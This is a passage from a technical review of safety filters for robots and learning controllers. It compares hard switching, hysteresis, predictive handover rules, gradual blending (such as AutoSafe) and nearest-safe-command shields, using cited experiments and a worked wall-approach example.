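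A simpler method, training without the filter but with a fixed penalty for each broken limit, did nearly as well, reaching 3.2. On a real Crazyflie, the penalty-trained policy was slightly smoother than the smoothest filter-trained policy, scoring 143.8 against 154.0, while the untreated policy scored 237.3. But the penalty-trained policy broke the limits in 14.3% of its training steps, compared with 2.7% for the smoothest filter-trained policy. The filter's main advantage was safer training, and much of the smoothness came from teaching the policy to keep away from the limits.

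*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) reports chattering on a humanoid robot whose reference motion led into an obstacle. Ordinary rewards may not correct this because, as Cao and colleagues explained, the outcome no longer depends on the policy's command once a shield overrides it. The proposed training therefore penalizes the policy for conflicts between its commands and the shield.

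### Return only if no further switch is coming

A supervisor that switches between whole policies can use prediction to decide when the fallback should hand back control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a set of trigger states in which a four-legged robot is close to falling but the fallback can still save it. For one robot, these include a body height below 0.4 metres and a tilt above 0.26 radians (15 degrees). The fallback takes over in any trigger state and returns control only if a simulation of the task policy reaches no trigger state in the next *w* steps.

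Phan and colleagues had described a similar rule, but they tested one based on distance. At the wall, predicting half a second ahead gives the same result as a half-metre hysteresis band. The task policy covers half a metre toward the wall in that time, so the simulation stays clear of the line only if it starts at least 1.5 metres from the wall. But the width of the band now depends on how the task policy would move. If it would approach at 2 metres per second, the fallback keeps control until 2 metres from the wall. Control returns at once if the task policy has found a route away from the wall, as with Wintz and Sanfelice's rate threshold. Like a fixed band, the rule can leave the fallback in control permanently in a narrow passage.

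Yang and colleagues varied *w* in a simulated "catwalk" task, in which the robot learns to walk with its feet close together. One time step is 0.016 seconds.

| Prediction | Falls | Uses of the fallback | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 5 steps | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| 10 steps | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 15 steps | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| 20 steps | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |

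Looking 20 steps ahead reduced falls by 63% but increased use of the fallback by 83%. Yang and colleagues introduced the rule to prevent frequent switching, but this table doesn't show whether it did, because the uses appear to be steps under the fallback, as in their real-world results, rather than handovers.

The robot experiments do not test the prediction either. The onboard computer was too slow for it, so the fallback simply kept control for one second each time. With this timer, a Unitree A1 learned three skills:

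- an efficient gait that used 34% less energy than its normal trot, with no falls in 45 minutes;
- a catwalk with its feet 40.9% closer together than normal, with no falls in 29 minutes;
- balancing on two legs by hopping up to four times, with fewer than five falls in 28 minutes.

The fallback's share of steps fell from 20% to nearly zero for the efficient gait, but only from 82.5% to 67.5% for the two-legged balance. Learning caused both declines, since the return rule did not change.

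### What three shields check

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, April 2026) compares three shields that rely on simulating a fallback. Each must verify that the fallback could still bring the system to a terminal safe set, but they start the fallback at different moments.

A *backup barrier function* is based on predicting what would happen if the fallback started immediately. The states from which the fallback would succeed form the safe set. The shield makes the smallest correction that keeps the state inside this set, and the fallback itself never takes control.

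Model predictive shielding, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), simulates the task policy for one update and then the fallback. The task policy acts if this simulation succeeds, and otherwise the fallback acts.

*gatekeeper* tries many switching times, up to a chosen horizon, and finds the longest period the task policy can act before a successful handover. The task policy keeps control if this period is longer than zero. Model predictive shielding is the special case that tries only one switching time.

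The difference matters when the fallback is temporarily the more dangerous choice. In one simulation, a car drove in a clear lane, and its fallback was to move to an empty lane on the far side of another vehicle. Driving straight on was safe, but the first two shields intervened because they evaluated the task policy by whether an early lane change would work.

In the other simulation, a robot had to get down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback drove the robot into a pocket in the side wall. Each simulation ran five times.

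| Shield | Task command unchanged, hallway | Reached the goal | Task command unchanged, highway | Computing time, hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| backup barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% | 10.3 ms |
| model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% | 1.3 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% | 10.9 ms |

The first two shields sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, and it never got through. With gatekeeper, the robot hid there once, then left as soon as it would be able to retreat later. Testing the switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time to 1.3 milliseconds.

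Kim and colleagues report the share of time under the task policy but do not measure switching frequency. At the wall, that share was two-thirds for every band width and every switching rate. The hallway paths show that gatekeeper prevented repeated retreats there, but its rule does not prevent chattering in general.

Looking ahead would not help at the wall. With updates every 0.05 seconds, the fallback moves the robot from 1.00 to 1.10 metres in one step. The task policy can then act safely for 0.1 seconds, and because this is longer than zero, gatekeeper returns control to it. Two steps later the robot is back at 1.00 metre. Both gatekeeper and model predictive shielding would switch 13 times a second, the same as a single threshold. A designer could fix this by keeping the fallback in control until the safe period reaches half a second, which combines gatekeeper's search with Yang and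 colleagues' return rule.

### Planning a way round

Returning control at a better time does not help if the fallback always leads back to the same obstacle. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) found that with ordinary model predictive shielding, interventions often became more frequent as training went on. The policy learned to head more directly for the goal, encountered the obstacles on the way, and repeatedly triggered the shield.

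This version replaces the fallback's command with the first step of a short plan. A planner searches five steps ahead for the actions with the best reward, including the learned policy's estimate of later reward. It considers only states from which the ordinary fallback could still recover, and that fallback takes over if the search fails. The learned policy also trains on the planner's actions.

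In eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, the shield intervened an average of 24.7 times per episode, compared with 124.1 for the ordinary version. The difference was largest in a task with two rotating walls (24.2 against 239.8) and much smaller in another task (105.2 against 144.9). These figures are the most direct evidence that planning ahead reduces interventions, although they combine the effects of the planner and the training. The planner took 0.4 seconds for each step on which it ran, which is too slow for most robots without faster code.

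A predictive filter can get stuck for a similar reason if it follows only one of the task policy's possible maneuvers. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) simulated a car that could park in any of four places, with a learned policy for each. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the side the combined policy initially favored. A filter that stayed close to the likeliest maneuver stopped near the wall and succeeded in none of those 50 cases, even though it looked 2 seconds ahead.

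The paper's filter searches for the safe path with the highest probability under all four maneuvers together. It can move from a blocked maneuver to an open one without a separate switching rule. It reached a parking place in 99 of the 100 scenarios, without a collision. Minimizing future corrections to a single plan would not have solved this problem, because the plan had become impossible.

### What the prediction needs

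The one-step filter needs only the task policy's present command, so the policy can be a person. The multi-step filter, gatekeeper, and Yang and colleagues' rule also need the commands the policy would give in states it has not reached yet. A program can compute these by running a copy of a neural network, but it cannot get them from a human driver. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* reports comparable results with simple approximations of the policy, such as a linear controller, which may be the only option when the real policy cannot be simulated. A policy that acts partly at random causes a milder problem, because a simulated run may differ from the real one.

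All these methods also need a model, which may be wrong. If the multi-step filter mispredicts the commands the task policy will request, it corrects too early or too late, but the separate safety limits still hold. If the model is wrong about how the machine moves, the limits become unreliable. Suppose gatekeeper approves half a second of task control at 1.5 metres from the wall, with no further checks during that time. An unexpected gust that adds 0.5 metres per second to the robot's speed toward the wall would bring it to 0.75 metres from the wall. Checking every 0.05 seconds would limit the overshoot to 7.5 centimetres.

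Designers usually allow for model error by planning with wider margins, which leaves less room for the task. These margins kept the quadrotor well short of its limits in the 2023 flights. In the 2024 flights, the largest measured error was 0.127, but the researchers designed for 0.052 because the largest values were outliers. They also let the filter exceed the limits slightly, with a penalty, so that it could always find a plan. Both choices are practical, but the strict guarantee no longer covers those flights.

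A detailed simulator reduces the error but runs more slowly. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that runs a walking policy in a full physics simulation for the next five footsteps and changes the footsteps only if it predicts a collision. The filter can plan 3 times a second while the policy runs 50 times a second because the policy can follow an older footstep plan while the filter prepares the next one. In simulation, the filter reduced collisions more than two filters with simplified models did, but it had exact knowledge of every obstacle. The paper reports collisions and changes to the footsteps, but not how often the filter intervened.

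Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the need for an accurate model by learning the parameters of a predictive filter's optimization problem through trial and error. They keep the problem's structure, which still allows a formal check of the finished filter. In their simulations, the learned filter was safer than a conventional predictive filter, intervened less and needed less computing at each step.

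## Can a gradual handover replace the switch?

A supervisor can mix the commands of two policies instead of choosing between them, giving the fallback more weight as danger gets closer. Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues developed such a blend in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) because their original supervisor could chatter. That supervisor let the task policy give any command while the system was inside a precomputed safe set, and handed control to the fallback at the boundary.

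### Why a weaker wind causes chattering

Their fallback gives the command that best resists a disturbance, such as wind, up to a known strength. Against the worst disturbance, this command just holds the state on the boundary, so the fallback stays in control. If the disturbance is weaker, the fallback pushes the state back inside, where the task policy regains control and may steer it back to the boundary. A disturbance that keeps changing between strong and weak can make the supervisor switch just as often. In a simulation, rounding errors alone can push the state back and forth across the boundary.

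The robot at the wall shows the same effect. If the wind blows toward the wall at 2 metres per second, the fallback cancels it and the robot stays at 1 metre. If the wind drops to 1.5, the fallback moves the robot away from the wall at 0.5 metres per second, and the task policy then brings it back at 2.5. Because this task policy always returns the robot to the line, even a steady wind causes chattering if it is weaker than the worst case.

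Kaynama and colleagues considered keeping each controller in charge for a minimum time, but concluded that this would not ensure safety in their design. Instead, they blended in the fallback's command gradually inside the safe set, based on a measure of how close the state is to the boundary. The measure is 0 at the center of the set and 1 at the boundary. The fallback has no weight until the measure reaches a chosen value, and its weight then rises linearly to 1 at the boundary. If the chosen value is 0.8, for example, the fallback has half the weight at 0.9.

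The command no longer jumps at the boundary, because the fallback already has full weight there. Under the worst disturbance, the state approaches the boundary more and more slowly without reaching it, and a weaker disturbance keeps it farther away. Kaynama and colleagues call the blend a heuristic. They prove that the command is continuous at the switch, but not that the number of switches is bounded.

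### A blend at the wall

Let the task policy's weight *α* rise in a straight line from 0 at *d* = 1 to 1 at *d* = 1 + *w*, and give the fallback the rest. Between these distances the robot's velocity is

*d*′ = −*α* + 2(1 − *α*) = 2 − 3*α* and *y*′ = *α*.

The distance stops changing when *α* is 2/3, which happens at *d* = 1 + 2*w*/3. With *w* = 0.3 metres, the robot settles 1.2 metres from the wall and moves along it at 2/3 of a metre per second. A hysteresis band gives the same average speed, but with switches. In the 2-metre-per-second wind, the equation becomes *d*′ = −3*α*. The gap to the line then shrinks by the same proportion every second and never reaches zero, as in Kaynama and colleagues' argument.

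A blend also reduces the effect of sensor noise. With *w* = 0.3, a reading that is wrong by 3 centimetres changes the commanded speed away from the wall by 0.3 metres per second, whereas the same error can change it by 3 metres per second with a single threshold.

The drawback of blending is that the fallback interferes earlier. A robot that drives parallel to the wall at 1.2 metres is in no danger, and a supervisor with a hard switch would leave it alone. The blend pushes it out to 1.3 metres and slows it down on the way. Blending also doesn't help when the goal is behind the wall, since the robot still gets stuck, now at 1.2 metres. Bonet and colleagues proved that if the motion depends nonlinearly on the command, the blend can also take the robot to a different place than fast switching would.

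### A steep blend can still chatter

So far the blend has reacted continuously. Now suppose the supervisor reads the distance every *T* seconds and holds its command in between. If the robot is a small distance *x* from where it should settle, its speed is −3*x*/*w*, so at the next reading it is

*x*(1 − 3*T*/*w*)

away. With *T* = 0.05 seconds, the factor in brackets is negative if *w* is below 0.15 metres, which means that the robot overshoots at every reading. If *w* is below 0.075 metres, the factor is also larger than 1 in size, and the overshoots grow.

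| Width of blend (m) | Factor per reading | Settling distance (m) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2 | none | swings irregularly between 1.00 and 1.10 m |
| 0.10 | −0.5 | 1.07 | overshoots, then settles |
| 0.15 | 0 | 1.10 | settles in one step |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.20 | settles without overshoot |

The swings in the first row stop growing once the robot leaves the blending zone and one policy has all the weight, and by then they are about as large as with a single threshold. The requirement is stricter with a delay of 0.1 seconds, when the swings die out only if *w* is more than about 0.24 metres. The width a blend needs therefore depends on the machine's reaction time, much as the width of a hysteresis band depends on the sensor error.

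### The nearest safe command

A shield can also make a gradual correction without fixing the mixture in advance. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built such a shield for human drivers in a racing simulator. It uses two learned quantities. The safety value *V* of a state is the smallest safety margin that the car will have from then on if it drives as safely as possible. *Q* is the same quantity if the car first carries out a given command *u*. The shield picks the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

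*Q*(*x*, *u*) ≥ *γV*(*x*), with *γ* between 0 and 1.

With *γ* = 0.9, the safety value may fall by at most 10% in one step. The shield can test commands directly with the learned *Q* and needs no equations of motion.

In the wall example, *V* is *d* − 1. With updates every 0.05 seconds and *γ* = 0.9, the robot can approach the wall at no more than 2(*d* − 1) metres per second, which is 1 metre per second at 1.5 metres from the wall, 0.5 at 1.25 metres and 0.2 at 1.1 metres. The smallest correction changes only the speed toward the wall, so the robot keeps its full speed of 1 metre per second along the wall, whereas the blend slows it to 2/3. The robot also cannot overshoot the line between readings, because the condition applies to the state at the next reading. Both advantages depend on an accurate *Q*.

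Oh and colleagues compared this shield with a hard switch that used the same learned values. The hard switch did nothing until *V* reached zero and then replaced the driver's command with the safest one. The 83 participants each drove for ten minutes, 29 with this shield, 29 with the hard switch and 25 with neither.

The gradual shield intervened more often, for 30.3% of the driving time against 19.7%, but it changed the driver's command less (by 0.184 against 0.305 on average, with steering, throttle and brake each on a scale from −1 to 1). The car's motion was less jerky, and the drivers felt more in control and more satisfied. Both shields were designed to prevent collisions and departures from the track, and the difference in failures between them was not statistically significant. The gradual shield significantly reduced failures compared with unassisted driving.

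This is good evidence that people prefer small, early corrections, although the drivers could not feel the car's acceleration. It is weaker evidence about chattering, because the study did not count separate interventions.

### A robot hand and a robot arm

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* tested similar shields on a robot hand that moves an object between its fingers without dropping it. The simulated comparison used a rubber duck as the object, with 1,024 runs of 50 goals each. The human-centered shield appears below at two settings.

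| Shield | Goals reached | Goals with a drop | Average time to first drop (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 |
| hard switching | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 |
| human-centered, milder setting | 87.4% | 6.6% | 185 |
| human-centered, stricter setting | 82.0% | 4.8% | 230 |
| learned correction | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 |

Hard switching caused many missed goals and prevented few drops. Its fallback controller ignores the goal and takes over only when the learned safety value predicts a drop. The researchers observed that an object in a seemingly stable grip can slip after a barely visible finger movement, so a shield that acts only after a warning may act too late.

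The shield in the last row adds a learned correction to every command. It has no fallback command to mix in, so it is not a weighted blend. In training, the correction network's reward was up to 1 point for each step on which the hand kept hold of the object, and less for larger corrections. On a real hand, with motion capture locating the object, the shield reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals, but the share of goals reached also fell, from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a wrist camera, drops fell from 88 to 46. The real-hand tests did not include hard switching.

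The results for a simulated robot arm were less clear. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* describes a shield that takes its safety rule from a sentence, such as an instruction to avoid the wine bottle. When the task policy's command fails the safety test, the shield samples up to 200 alternatives and picks the nearest one that passes. The other option was to switch straight to the fallback's command.

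Using the nearest safe command gave equal or better task success than hard switching in six of eight settings, but it reduced collisions in only one of the four settings where collisions were measured. The clearest gain came when the arm had to stack three blocks using camera images, where success was 52%, against 33% for hard switching. Many other differences were only a few percentage points, and with 50 scenes per setting, a single scene changes the success rate by 2 points.

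The sampling was also too slow for a real arm. Each step took about 220 milliseconds, compared with 43 for hard switching, and the arm needs a command every 50 milliseconds. The simulator waited for the shield.

The arm still jittered in front of obstacles. The researchers attribute this to the task policy, which follows a fixed plan and keeps trying to go through them. The safety test may also contribute, because it compares *Q* with a fixed threshold and, unlike the racing shield, does not slow the approach as the margin shrinks. The shield therefore makes only a small correction, at the last moment.

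### AutoSafe

Cao and colleagues return to a true blend in AutoSafe, a shield for policies that are still learning, which they published in June 2026. The machine carries out

*a* = (1 − *λ*)*a*<sub>task</sub> + *λa*<sub>safe</sub>,

where *λ* is the fallback's weight. To choose *λ*, they start from the safety margins of the two commands. Suppose the task policy's command falls short of the required margin by 0.2, after an allowance for the randomness of a learning policy, and the fallback's command exceeds it by 0.6. If the margin changes in a straight line between the two commands, a weight of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4 is just enough, because 3/4 × (−0.2) + 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.

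The quantities in this formula are hard to estimate during training, so AutoSafe uses a simpler curve with the same general behavior:

*λ* = (*e*<sup>p(1−m)</sup> − 1)/(*e*<sup>p</sup> − 1).

Here *m* is the safety margin on a scale from 1 (well inside the safe set) to 0 (at its boundary), and *p* determines how late the fallback comes in. At *m* = 0.1, the fallback has 85% of the weight if *p* = 1 and 8% if *p* = 25. A neural network trained along with the task policy sets *p* within this range.

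The blend also reduces exploration. A learning policy adds random variation to its commands to find better ones, and the blend multiplies the size of this variation by 1 − *λ*. With a fallback weight of 75%, a quarter of the variation remains.

AutoSafe keeps a hard trigger that sets *λ* to 1 as soon as the monitor detects an imminent violation. When the monitor checks only the state, this causes no jump, because the curve already reaches 1 at the boundary. When it also checks the proposed command, *λ* can jump to 1 from a much lower value, which makes the chattering of a hard switch possible again.

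A large *p* can also bring chattering back. Suppose *m* falls from 1 to 0 between 1.5 metres from the wall and 1 metre. With *p* = 25, the robot should settle about 2 centimetres outside the line. But with updates every 0.05 seconds, any deviation from that point changes sign and grows by half at every step. With updates every 0.02 seconds, the same curve works well.

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a hard switch to the same fallback on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The return is the total reward, so higher is better.

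| Task | Return, hard switch | Return, AutoSafe | Violations, hard switch | Violations, AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 | 477.7 | 0 | 0 |
| regulating blood glucose | −124.0 | −131.2 | 0 | 0 |
| flying a quadrotor to a goal | 17.5 | 740.8 | 50.0 | 0 |
| walking on uneven ground | 1,880.5 | 2,015.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The quadrotor result is by far the strongest. Hard switching was slightly better at controlling blood glucose, and the difference in the walking task is small compared with the variation between runs. AutoSafe also trained safely on a real cart-pole in three runs, with a small onboard computer sending 50 commands a second. The fallback's weight fell as the policy improved. These runs show that the blend works on hardware, but they did not include a hard switch for comparison.

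### What interventions do to a learning policy

Many training methods use a second network, called a critic, to estimate how good each command is, and then adjust the policy's commands in the direction that raises the estimate. A hard switch cuts off this signal while the fallback is in control. With a blend that gives the fallback a weight of *λ*, a change in the policy's command still has 1 − *λ* times its normal effect. At a fallback weight of 25%, three-quarters of the signal remains.

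A hard switch also leaves the critic no basis for ranking unsafe commands, because even very different ones lead to the same fallback command and the same result.

Cao and colleagues tested this on the simulated cart-pole. The fallback always brought the cart to position 0, while the task was to hold it at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres. The farther the target was from 0, the more the two policies conflicted. With the hard switch and a target of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, interventions became less frequent only until about 20,000 steps, when the critic's errors rose sharply. With AutoSafe, the policy relied less and less on the fallback at every target. The network also learned larger values of *p* when the conflict was stronger, which delayed the unhelpful fallback's intervention.

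Interventions do not always harm learning. In the 2024 quadrotor experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the fastest policy trained without a predictive filter needed 1.8 times as many steps to pass a return of 200, out of a possible 250, as one of the policies trained with the filter. Each step took about five times as long to compute with the filter, so needing fewer steps matters mainly when experience is hard to collect, as on a real robot.

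Two features of that training may explain the difference. The filter makes the smallest correction it can, so the executed command usually still depends on the policy's command. The reward also penalizes corrections, so two unsafe commands that lead to the same executed command earn different rewards. This gives the policy the information that a hard switch removes. A designer who must keep a hard switch could add such a penalty.

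The same experiments show why a policy should train with the filter it will use later. A policy trained without the filter or any penalty had a return of 222 on its own, but only 200 once the filter was added, because it kept proposing commands that the filter had to correct. A policy trained with the filter and a moderate penalty reached 214 with the filter but only 31 without it, because it had learned to rely on the corrections. With the heaviest penalty, the return was 202 either way, so the policy no longer depended on the filter but performed less well with it than the moderately penalized policy did.

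### Can a mixture of safe commands be unsafe?

The main objection to blending is that a mixture can be dangerous even if the fallback's command is safe. Suppose a vehicle drives forward at 1 metre per second toward a post that is 1 metre wide and 1 metre ahead. The task policy steers left at 1 metre per second and the fallback steers right at the same speed. Either command clears the post by half a metre. An equal mixture drives straight into it, and any constant mixture that gives the fallback between 25% and 75% of the weight also hits it.

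The formula behind AutoSafe's weights would not account for this danger. Both commands leave half a metre of clearance, so a straight line between them gives half a metre for every mixture. Cao and colleagues state this straight-line assumption and show how a small deviation from it affects the result, but the deviation here is large.

The vehicle is still safe if the fallback has full weight by the time the vehicle reaches the edge of the fallback's safe set, whatever mixture it followed before then. For example, if the vehicle is driving straight ahead, it can wait until it is half a metre from the post, and steering fully right from there just avoids it. Kaynama and colleagues' blend keeps their safety guarantee for the same reason. Their proof allows any permitted command inside the safe set, and in their systems the average of two permitted commands is also permitted.

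This answer requires an accurate safe set, plus a buffer for the distance the vehicle travels between updates. Without this buffer, when the fallback took full control only at the edge of its calculated safe set, AutoSafe averaged one violation per run in both the quadrotor and walking tasks. Mixing was probably not the only cause, since the hard switch averaged 53.6 violations in the quadrotor task and 1.4 in walking at the same setting. With the widest buffer that still left the task policy some control, neither shield had any violations, but the hard switch had the higher return in walking (1,970 against 1,479).

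A blend without a full takeover at the boundary lacks this protection. Cao and colleagues also tested AdaLam, an earlier method that chooses the weight only to improve task performance. It averaged about 47,000 violations per run on the quadrotor and 961 in walking.

A safer design checks the mixed command directly. The robot-hand study's version of the human-centered shield searches the line between the task policy's command and the fallback's for the command that passes the safety test and is closest to the task policy's. This avoids the straight-line assumption, but the check is only as accurate as the learned safety value.

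Checking the mixture can also bring back the jump that blending was supposed to remove. Suppose the vehicle is again 1 metre from the post and the task policy steers left at 0.5 metres per second, just fast enough to clear it. If the policy's leftward speed then drops slightly, its command becomes unsafe, and the nearest safe command on the line to the fallback is 0.5 metres per second to the right. The shield has to jump from left to right because every command in between would steer the vehicle into the post. A noisy sensor or policy could make it jump back and forth, so the shield still needs hysteresis to keep steering to the same side.
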